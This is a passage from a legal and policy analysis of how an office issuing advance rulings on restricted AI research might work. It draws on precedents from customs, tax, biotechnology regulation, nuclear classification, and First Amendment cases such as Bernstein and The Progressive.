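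A ruling binds customs staff at every port until CBP modifies or revokes it, provided that the goods match the sample or description and the stated facts prove correct. The regulations also let others cite the principle of a ruling as authority in transactions "involving the same circumstances", and customs brokers routinely do so, according to Tandom. But the regulations warn everyone except the addressee not to rely on the ruling, because CBP can sometimes change it without telling them.

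CBP must publish each ruling or open it to inspection within 90 days. Its public database, *CBP Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS)*, links rulings to the later ones that modified or revoked them, so readers can check whether a ruling still stands.

Officials who change their minds about a ruling within 60 days need only write to the person who received it. After that, the U.S. Code's *Interpretive rulings and decisions; public information* requires CBP to publish the proposed change, take comments for at least 30 days, and publish a final decision within 30 days after comments close. The decision takes effect 60 days later, so a ruling that officials consider wrong can remain in force for about four months after they propose to change it.

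The final notice also revokes rulings it does not name if they cover substantially identical goods, so CBP asks holders of such rulings to come forward when it proposes the change. If an importer has no ruling but CBP has treated its goods the same way nationwide for two years, based on an officer's actual decision, CBP must still give notice before changing that treatment. The importer has to prove the earlier treatment, entry by entry.

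### How much a ruling counts in court

The Mead Corporation imported day planners, which were ring binders with a calendar, an address section and space for daily notes. Customs let them in duty-free from 1989 until January 1993, when its headquarters ruled that they were bound diaries, subject to a 4 per cent duty. Mead protested, received a longer letter that relied partly on the Oxford English Dictionary, and then sued.

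The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Mead* (2001). At the time, a doctrine called Chevron deference often required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The justices refused, eight to one, to extend this deference to customs rulings. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, they noted that 46 offices issued 10,000 to 15,000 rulings a year, that most contained little or no reasoning, and that none bound third parties. They thought it "self-refuting" to suggest that letters produced at such a rate had the force of law. But courts could still give a ruling respect in proportion to its power to persuade, which depends on its thoroughness, the quality of its reasoning and its consistency with the agency's other rulings.

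The case went back to the appeals court, which was not persuaded. It decided that a diary records the past and that a ring binder is not bound, according to LexPlug's *The Mead Corporation v. United States*. The Supreme Court abandoned Chevron deference altogether in 2024, so agencies now depend more on persuading courts.

An AI ruling office could issue thousands of short clearances, which would protect their recipients if the law provided for it. But a judge would give them little weight when deciding whether someone else's research was allowed. To set precedent, the office would need to write full reasons for at least the disputed cases, which would take time and might disclose ideas it wants to contain.

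### Rulings that others cannot cite

The IRS publishes its private rulings with names and identifying details removed, but the tax code bars anyone from using or citing them as precedent. Officials can therefore answer one taxpayer without settling the question for others. Advisers still read the rulings for hints, which weakens the bar, and Givati argued that the IRS is stricter because it knows they will. The bar also means that a company refused a favourable ruling cannot complain that a rival with the same facts received one. Inconsistent rulings for competing AI laboratories would look like favouritism, even when they were not.

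In the European Union, a binding tariff information ruling issued by one member state applies in all the others, so importers look for a state likely to rule in their favor. Other importers may show the ruling to a court as evidence but cannot claim its binding force.

| | US customs ruling | US private tax ruling | EU tariff ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must honour it | All US customs staff | The IRS, for that taxpayer | Customs officials in every member state, and the importer |
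| Use by others | May cite the principle, at their own risk | May not cite it | May offer it as evidence |
| Duration | Until CBP changes it | Until the IRS revokes it or the law changes | Three years, unless the tariff changes first |

The EU's fixed term suits a fast-moving subject, because officials have to reconsider a ruling if its holder wants to keep it. If an AI office combined fixed terms with the American freedom to cite other people's rulings, it would have a usable record that stayed current.

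### How gene-splicing cases became exemptions

If an office keeps giving the same answer, it can replace the rulings with a general exemption. NIH did this with genetic engineering. It set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, after leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments, and issued its first Guidelines in 1976. These prohibited several kinds of experiment, including those that used more than 10 litres of culture or would give microbes new drug resistance. Researchers who wanted an exception had to apply to the committee, which advised NIH's director.

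Much of the early gene-splicing work used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in people. In 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that gene splicing was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. NIH exempted the first classes of experiment in revised Guidelines that took effect in January 1979, and over the next few years it freed most work in K-12 and baker's yeast from prior review. Today's Guidelines still list these organisms, so a biologist can look up whether an experiment is exempt.

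The committee's work on gene therapy followed the same course more slowly. It examined the first human trials one by one around 1990, lost its power to approve them in 1997, and from 2016 reviewed only exceptional proposals. In 2019, NIH ended the reviews, renamed the committee and broadened its remit.

NIH could relax its rules because it had direct evidence about the risk. Laboratories had done a great many experiments without causing outbreaks, and anyone could test K-12's weakness. An AI office could check whether the methods it cleared later sped up general-purpose models. But a few years without such a case would be weaker evidence, since a method can look minor until someone tries it at scale. AI research also has no weakened system like K-12, in which almost any experiment is safe.

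### The "Am I Regulated" letters

The US Department of Agriculture also turned individual answers into a general rule, but a court then struck the rule down. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) first regulated genetically engineered plants in 1987. At the time, breeders usually inserted genes using a bacterium that causes plant disease, so the regulations applied to plants made with material from "plant pests". According to *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions*, by 2010 some developers used no plant pest, or left no trace of one in the finished plant, and they began writing to ask whether the regulations covered their plants. APHIS made this a procedure called "Am I Regulated?".

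APHIS's *Am I Regulated? (AIR) Process Guide for Submission of AIR Inquiries* (2025) tells developers to name the species, the intended trait and the source and function of each piece of DNA in the construct. They must also explain how they will confirm that the change worked. The agency promises an answer within 120 days of receiving a sufficiently detailed letter, barring unforeseeable circumstances. It then posts the letter and the reply online with confidential details removed. Officials decide only whether the plant meets the definition and do not assess its risk.

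Each reply concerned one plant, but *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* inferred from the published replies that small insertions and deletions were outside the rules if no foreign genes remained in the plant. According to the *Meeting report of the OECD conference on “Genome Editing”*, the Secretary of Agriculture issued a statement in March 2018 that listed types of edit, including deletions, as unregulated. Two years later the department rewrote its regulations and exempted many plants that breeders could have produced conventionally.

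The new regulations also made some rulings apply beyond the original applicant. When APHIS reviewed a plant and found no need to regulate it, the agency added the combination of species, trait and biological mechanism to a public table. Anyone else's plant with the same combination was then exempt. The first three entries, in 2022, were a tomato, a corn and a potato (*APHIS Publishes Three Regulatory Status Reviews*, 2022).

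In December 2024 a federal judge in California struck the regulations down. According to Kershen (2025), in *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, the judge found that the department had not adequately explained why it left out the risk of creating noxious weeds, or why it exempted plants that resembled conventional ones when conventional breeding can also produce pests and weeds. Kershen, who openly favours agricultural biotechnology, thinks the judge misunderstood the science. Even so, the court overturned the rule because it found the reasons inadequate, despite a long run of consistent answers.

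The judge cancelled the rule only for the future. At least 99 plants already had exemptions under it, and the judge thought undoing them would risk chaos. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, earlier answers remain valid, and the agency reopened "Am I Regulated?" in January 2025.

Figures in APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* suggest that developers value such protection. The agency answered 168 letters in the ten fiscal years to 2020, and 85 of those answers came in the final year, probably because developers wanted a reply before the procedure closed that June. An AI office should expect a similar rush whenever it announces that a boundary will move. The agency's average reply took 326 days in fiscal 2017 and 28 days in fiscal 2025, when it answered 69 letters.

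The department is now trying again to make its decisions carry over. Developers who insert the same gene into the same crop a second time must currently petition again for release from regulation. A planned rule would apply the first decision to later versions. The department sent the rule to the White House for review in June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). A month earlier, USDA asked in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) whether the agency should keep treating engineered organisms differently at all.

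### When an old ruling decides a new case

Customs officials and APHIS had to judge for themselves when two cases were alike. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define precisely when they are. John Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) describes a case by its factors, the facts that favor one side or the other. On the simplest account, a past decision binds a new case that is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

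Let C(X) be the factors that favour clearing project X and R(X) the factors that favour restricting it. If the office cleared X, it must also clear a new project Y when

C(X) ⊆ C(Y) and R(Y) ⊆ R(X)

The first condition means that Y has every point in its favour that X had, and the second means that Y has no point against it that X lacked. For measured quantities, "at least as strong" means a number that is no worse. The same test, with the sides swapped, shows when an earlier restriction binds.

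Suppose the office has issued three rulings. A method that would work in many fields, a larger test and a larger efficiency gain all count towards restriction, while a narrow application counts towards clearance.

| Ruling | General method | Application | Largest test | Gain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Narrow: photographs of crops | 10^20 FLOP | 1.5 | Not restricted |
| B | Yes | Broad: text of all kinds | 10^20 FLOP | 3 | Banned |
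| C | Yes | Narrow: earthquake records | 10^21 FLOP | 4 | Controlled |

A fourth group has a general method for spotting leaks in water pipes. It has tested the method with 5 × 10^19 FLOP and found a gain of 1.4. The application is narrow, as in ruling A, and both the compute and the gain are lower than in that ruling. Ruling A therefore settles the case, and the office must either clear the project or admit that its ruling on the crop photographs was wrong.

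A fifth group also works on hearing aids with a general method. Its largest test used 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and it found a gain of 2.5. Both numbers are higher than in ruling A, so A does not require the office to clear the project, and both are lower than in ruling C, so C does not require the office to restrict it. Ruling B does not settle the case either, because it concerned a broad application. The office may therefore decide either way, and its decision will bind later cases.

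In Horty's fuller account, which develops an idea of the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, the stated reason also matters. Suppose the group in ruling A had promised not to release its code. On the simple account, a later group that makes no such promise has a weaker case, so ruling A does not bind. On the fuller account, the ruling protects the later group too if the office wrote that it cleared the project because the application was narrow, since the promise was not part of that reason. A ruling therefore decides more cases when its stated reason includes fewer facts.

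The model cannot determine whether a method is general, which is often what the parties dispute. It also assumes that everyone agrees which side each factor favours. The size of the largest test, for example, could favour either side. A small test gives less evidence that a method is dangerous, but also less evidence that it is safe, and some methods improve with scale. An office that used the model would have to publish its list of factors first and defend it.

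### Drift, imitation and age

Consistent rulings can still lead the office to clear work it never meant to allow. Suppose that, starting from ruling A, each new applicant reports a gain 10 per cent higher than the last one cleared. Each step looks trivial, so the office clears them all. After 15 steps the gain has reached 1.5 × 1.1^15, or about 6.3, well above the gain of 4 in ruling C. None of the 15 clearances contradicts ruling C, because the applicants kept their tests small.

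The office could reduce drift by comparing each project with the original ruling instead of the most recent one. It could also rule on hypothetical cases, which CBP refuses to do. If it announced in advance that it would restrict a narrow, general method with a gain of 3 in a test of 10^19 FLOP, the sequence would have to stop after seven steps.

Applicants may also design a project around a favourable ruling. Ford imported Transit Connect vans with rear seats so that they would enter the United States as passenger vehicles, at 2.5 per cent duty, instead of as cargo vans, at 25 per cent. It removed the seats soon after the vans cleared customs. An appeals court ruled against the company in 2019, and in 2024 it paid $365 million to settle the government's claims. An AI group could just as easily add crop photographs to a project on general training methods, and a model trained on past rulings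 could suggest wording for the application.

Copying a ruling is harmless if the project matches it. A group that designs its work to stay within ruling A's limits is doing what the office wants. The problem is a project that matches the ruling only in its description, so anyone who cites a ruling should have to report results afterwards, including any tests outside the stated application.

New methods can make old rulings misleading in either direction. Because the 1987 plant regulations depended on a tool that breeders stopped needing, some newer plants escaped them. The opposite happened in New Zealand, where the law exempted plants altered with chemicals or radiation. In 2013 the environmental regulator decided that two gene-editing techniques were similar enough to qualify. Kershen describes how the High Court overruled the regulator the next year, holding that the list of exempt techniques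 was complete and that officials could not extend it by analogy. In 2018 the EU's highest court similarly limited the EU's exemption to techniques with a long safety record.

Those courts had a reasonable argument. Lawmakers had exempted familiar techniques because people understood them. The same argument applies when someone cites a ruling about transformers for a new kind of network. An AI office should have to decide such cases afresh, and the law creating it should state whether its lists are complete or only examples.

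### People who relied on a ruling

Some clearances will turn out to be mistakes, and by then other researchers may have relied on them. The rulings proposed earlier would protect only the original applicant, even though the office would publish them partly to guide everyone else.

The law gave Mead little protection when Customs reversed its position in January 1993, because Congress did not require notice of such changes until that December. CBP's current procedure is fairer to importers, but it takes four months, and an AI office could not wait that long to withdraw a dangerous clearance.

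A withdrawal could instead take effect at once for everyone, with a hearing afterwards for people who objected. Researchers who wanted protection under somebody else's ruling could file a one-page notice naming the ruling and their project. They would then be safe from prosecution for anything they did before the withdrawal, provided their project matched the ruling. The office would also know from the notices whom to warn, whereas CBP has to ask holders of similar rulings to identify themselves.

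### When the reasons are the secret

All of this assumes that researchers can read the rulings, but the reasons for a ban may teach readers the idea the office wants to contain. A ruling that said "Banned, because skipping these comparisons makes language models four times cheaper to train" would explain the ban clearly, but it would also tell readers how to cut training costs.

An early nuclear secret shows that a published ruling might help a reader even if it left out the technical details. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of classification which suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently had its scientists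 seen the American result. Even without the measurement, a published ruling restricting work on graphite would have been enough to make them check their figures.

Existing procedures for editing rulings protect a company's secrets from its rivals. APHIS requires developers who claim confidentiality to supply a public version of their letter and justify what they removed. CBP tells applicants if it rejects a confidentiality claim and gives them 10 working days to ask to withdraw their ruling request. But an AI applicant might be eager to publish, so the office would have to do the editing itself.

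A redacted summary could give only the factors. The table of rulings A to C is nearly enough for a later applicant to work with, and it reveals nothing about how the methods work. But it shows that a fourfold gain is possible on earthquake records, so a rival would know where to look. The office could leave out the field and publish bands, such as "gain above 3", instead of exact figures, though broader bands would settle fewer cases as well as disclose less.

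Clearances are usually safer to publish than refusals, because the office does not mind people having the ideas in them. If it published only clearances, the pipe-leak group could still work out that its project was allowed. But a group whose project resembled the one in ruling C would think its case was open when a secret ruling had already decided it. That is tolerable if the group can ask without being punished for it. But it would be unfair to prosecute someone for failing to follow a precedent they could not read.

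Delayed release works well for secrets that lose their value. During a long halt, an efficient training method might stay useful for decades, so publishing the reasons for a ruling after five years would only postpone the problem. It would make more sense to release them once the same method had appeared independently in public or the office had moved the boundary. Even then, official confirmation can show a reader which of ten rumoured methods works. For this reason, US officials who hold nuclear secrets are not allowed to confirm or deny classified information that appears in the press.

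The third option is a classified guide. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. Because no official could rule on every such document from first principles, specialists write guides that list topics and mark which are secret, and trained reviewers compare documents with the guides. Many guides are themselves classified. The Energy Department publishes coarser rules, under which basic science is presumed unclassified and detailed weapon designs are presumed secret. It has also published lists of what it has declassified since 1946.

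An AI office could copy this arrangement, with a public guide to the broad categories and a secret one containing the exact methods and thresholds. Its reviewers would be more consistent, and applicants would at least know which areas to ask about. But the line would be harder to draw than in nuclear physics. Few people discover a weapon design while working on something else, but a medical-imaging group can find a better training method by accident. The secret guide would also be worth stealing, because it would list the most promising ideas in the field with the failures already removed. The office should therefore give each reviewer only the parts relevant to their cases.

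## Legal limits on ruling before research begins

A researcher who is barred from publishing, perhaps for reasons given only in a secret guide, may well sue. In the United States, the result would depend on what the ruling forbids. The office could stop the imaging group from training its model, sharing the code that selects patches, or publishing a paper about the method.

The First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech", protects a research paper more strongly than the experiment or code behind it. Running an experiment is mostly conduct, and governments routinely restrict dangerous conduct. The Supreme Court has never held that the Constitution protects experiments as such. Code is harder to classify because it both explains a method to people and makes a computer carry it out. A paper only informs its readers, so a government that bans one is suppressing an idea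 because of what somebody might do with it.

AI blurs these categories. In the draft-card case *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court let the government restrict conduct that also expresses something if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and goes no further than necessary. A cap on FLOP would probably meet that standard. A ban on testing one particular training method is more doubtful, because its purpose is to stop people from learning whether the method works.

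### When the government may stop a publication

A prior restraint is a government bar on speech before publication, as opposed to punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, which forbid a publication outright, from administrative ones, which require a licence first. They argue that enforcing a scheme to classify AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional.

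The government can overcome that presumption on national security grounds only by showing that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice Potter Stewart wrote those words in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Nixon administration failed to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Classifying the history did not by itself bind the newspapers, so the government had to ask a court for an order. A ruling of "Banned" might likewise have little force against a journal until a judge backed it.

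Most AI papers would fail this test. The damage from a better training method might well be irreparable, since nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. But the damage would come only after other people had built something dangerous with the method, so it would hardly be direct or immediate. The "surely" requirement would also be hard to meet, because in the earlier example of reviewers who were right 80 per cent of the time, only 17 per cent of the projects they flagged were dangerous.

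The government's best precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. Supporters of an AI ban similarly worry that a paper would bring superintelligence closer without creating it.

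The comparison is weaker in other ways. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known, and the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed the government to seek such orders. In September 2025, Mark and Scher pointed out that there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. New evidence that AI is dangerous would help the government only if it also showed what a particular paper would add to the danger.

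*The Progressive* also does not bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed it. After about six months another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, so others could repeat what he did. Others could likely reproduce many training methods in the same way.

Punishing authors after publication would avoid the presumption against prior restraints, but a law aimed at what a paper teaches would normally still need a compelling reason and a narrow scope. Mark and Scher take some encouragement from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even without proof that an attack was imminent. However, that law covered only help given in coordination with those groups, and a researcher who posts a paper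 publicly is not coordinating with anyone.

### What the courts decided about Bernstein's code

The longest test of a licensing scheme for research code began in February 1995, when Daniel Bernstein sued over the State Department's rulings on Snuffle. Snuffle was an encryption method, although Mark and Scher describe it as a program for finding security flaws. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the code Bernstein submitted filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added the missing hash function.

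In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption was an unlawful prior restraint. But three weeks earlier, President Clinton had ordered that regulation of civilian encryption move to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge a new set of rules. He won again in August 1997, and an appeals panel upheld that decision by two votes to one in May 1999.

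The panel found three faults in Commerce's scheme:

- **It applied directly to scientific expression.** Cryptographers use source code to convey ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority replied that a little functionality could not cancel all protection for speech.
- **Officials had almost unlimited discretion.** They could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".
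- **The procedure could go on for ever.** Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Internal appeals had no firm deadline either, and no court could review the final decision.

Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that academics sometimes use code to express ideas. But he thought most people want encryption code to encrypt things, so exporting it was more like supplying a tool. In his view, Bernstein could challenge how the rules applied to him but could not have the whole scheme struck down. An AI developer who releases a finished training program would face the same objection.

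The majority called its decision narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. Mark and Scher report that the court refused to treat object code as speech, and they use this to argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. They may be right about weights, since people don't discuss ideas by exchanging billions of numbers, but the Bernstein panel did not decide whether object code is speech.

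On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor. Lawyers can still borrow the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place. The court cancelled the rehearing in January 2000 and sent the case back to Judge Patel in April, according to Bernstein's *Documents in chronological order*.

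Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, because cryptographers had to send their software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce the rules against cryptographers working together at conferences, according to Bernstein's statement on the Politech mailing list. Judge Patel dismissed the case in 2003 and told Bernstein he could return if the government seriously threatened to enforce the rules (McCullagh, 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*). Bernstein's summary on cr.yp.to says she dismissed it because the dispute was not yet ripe, while Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says it was because he lacked standing to sue. On either account, she did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

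After more than eight years in court, Bernstein therefore gained most of the freedom he wanted but no lasting precedent. A government defending an AI research ban could likewise relax the rule each time a researcher seemed likely to win.

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) explains that *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from a different appeals court, became the leading decision on code. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also weigh what the code can do. Courts have since upheld many restrictions on software, as well as the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. A ban on releasing efficient training code would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than a ban on the paper describing it.

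### Whether a court can correct the ruling itself

Phil Karn's lawsuit raised the more basic question of whether a judge could review the State Department's ruling on his floppy disk at all. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the government's designation of items as munitions. Karn argued that this bar applied only to the munitions list itself, and that a judge could still decide whether his disk was on it. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey in Washington disagreed and refused to consider whether officials had classified the disk correctly.

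Judge Richey considered Karn's free-speech claim but rejected it because the government was restricting the disk for what it could do, not for the ideas it expressed. Less than a month later, Judge Patel let Bernstein's constitutional claims against the same rules go ahead. In 1997, an appeals court sent Karn's case back because the rules had changed, without settling the disagreement.

If a law on AI research copied that bar on review, the imaging group could challenge the ruling in court only by showing that it violated the Constitution. The group could not ask a court to correct a plain mistake, such as an official confusing its method with another. The law should let applicants challenge the classification itself and let judges consult independent technical experts.

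### What the censor has to do

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out the safeguards that the Bernstein panel later applied. Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland convicted him, although it conceded that the censors would have approved the film. The Court overturned the conviction because anyone whose film the censors rejected had to sue and could wait a long time for a decision.

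The first three rows below are the Freedman safeguards. The fourth comes from other cases on licensing speech.

| Safeguard | Commerce's encryption rules in 1999 | Requirement for a ruling office |
|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed deadline | 90 days, but none after referral to the president | One time limit covering referrals and internal appeals |
| Prompt court review | None | A judge's decision within weeks, with access to secret evidence |
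| Burden on the censor | The panel did not reach this point | The office must sue and prove its case, or the author may publish |
| Clear criteria | "National security and foreign policy interests" | Published tests, such as a threshold for efficiency gains |

Courts have not settled whether the government must always be the one to sue. In 1990, three justices thought it need not sue when applicants have enough at stake to go to court themselves. A large AI company would probably sue over a valuable product, but a doctoral student with one paper might give up. That is a good reason to require the office to go to court, even if the Constitution does not.

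These requirements would change some of the procedures proposed earlier. Treating silence as refusal might be lawful for a dangerous experiment, but probably not for a paper. The 60-day hold on the imaging group's paper would be easier to defend if it ended automatically unless the office had gone to court. A secret guide could help reviewers recognise dangerous methods, but the office could not easily use it to show that its criteria were clear.

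The office would also have to choose its cases carefully. With 5,000 requests a year and the 23 per cent flagging rate from the earlier example, it would have about 1,150 flagged projects. Suing over every one would mean 22 new cases a week, most of them about harmless work. It could instead restrict experiments where it had good grounds and sue only over the few papers it could prove were dangerous. Even with the safeguards, an outright ban on a paper would still have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard.

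Making requests voluntary would solve only part of the problem. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent booksellers lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of prior restraint, even though the commission could not ban anything itself. But the Court added that officials may consult privately with people to help them obey a valid law. An advance ruling that a researcher requests resembles that kind of help. The arrangement would look more like Rhode Island's if the office also sent journals unrequested warnings.

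### How quickly an American agency could move

An American office that rules on AI research in advance would need a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has such authority over AI research. They also doubt that a president could create that authority under the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defence.

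Even with authority, the agency would need time to change its general rules. A significant rule may spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 60 days open for public comment, then up to 90 more days in a final review. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting and answering comments. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the computing power needed for a given capability would halve in that time.

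Even the request form would need White House clearance, which the Paperwork Reduction Act requires before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people. This is why the State Department keeps publishing notices about its commodity jurisdiction form. Mark and Scher estimate that clearance can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 with the final 60-day review included. An office could therefore wait almost nine months to add a question about a new kind of training method.

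Agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause or when a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, which might include carrying out a treaty. A 2012 audit found that agencies had issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, and a judge struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport partly because officials had misused that exception. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to write exemptions into the law.

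Individual rulings are faster than general rules because the comment requirements don't apply to decisions about one applicant. The office could respond to a new method by ruling on the first project that used it. But it could not safely rely on unpublished rulings to prosecute other people, since a criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids.

### Academic freedom in Germany and the EU

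Article 5 of Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, and the Federal Constitutional Court applies this to the whole process, from choosing a question to publishing the results. The article contains no general exception to this freedom, so the state may restrict research only to protect other constitutional values, such as life and health.

That sounds stricter than American law, but German judges have allowed restrictions on less evidence. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld tight rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of field sites and liability for contamination. The court accepted that the rules burdened researchers but let lawmakers act while the long-term effects were uncertain. A German ban on risky AI experiments could rely on the same reasoning.

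Reviewing papers in advance might be harder to defend. Article 5 also prohibits censorship, which the Constitutional Court understands to mean a requirement to get official approval before publication. A German ruling office might therefore have more freedom than an American one to stop an experiment, but no more freedom to block publication of its results.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research and academic freedom. It binds EU institutions, and national governments when they carry out EU law. Any limit must have a basis in law, be proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had violated academic freedom with a law aimed at the Central European University. By then the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna, so the ruling came too late to prevent the move.

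### Appealing against an international office

MIRI's draft would give the power to define Restricted Research to an international body, which researchers usually could not sue in national courts. A researcher could instead sue the domestic agency that enforced the body's ruling. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, similarly sued over the EU's freeze of his assets after a United Nations committee put him on a sanctions list in 2001. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it.

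The UN responded by appointing an ombudsperson to review such listings. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it is removed after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the dispute to the Security Council. An AI agreement could give a similar reviewer the power to clear a project unless both the United States and China objected. Under MIRI's draft, either country could block the clearance alone.

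The European Patent Office, also an international body, has a more court-like system. An inventor whose application it refuses has two months to appeal to a board whose members routinely handle technical detail and do not take instructions from the office's management. A similar board for AI research could hear appeals directly from researchers, which MIRI's draft does not allow. It might also protect its parent body from national courts. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the European Space Agency's immunity from a lawsuit partly because the workers who sued had a reasonable alternative way to pursue their claims.

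International rulings would not automatically become American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, were not enforceable in American courts. If the head of the technical body MIRI proposes changed what counts as Restricted Research, an American researcher might face no new legal duty until Congress or an authorised agency adopted the change.

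A treaty also cannot override the First Amendment. An American court could therefore let a researcher publish work that the international office had banned, which would put the United States in breach of its promise not to assist such research. The Senate faced a similar conflict when the United States joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, and it refused to accept any duty to restrict protected speech. A similar reservation to an AI agreement would leave the ban on experiments in place but let American researchers publish some findings that China had agreed to suppress.
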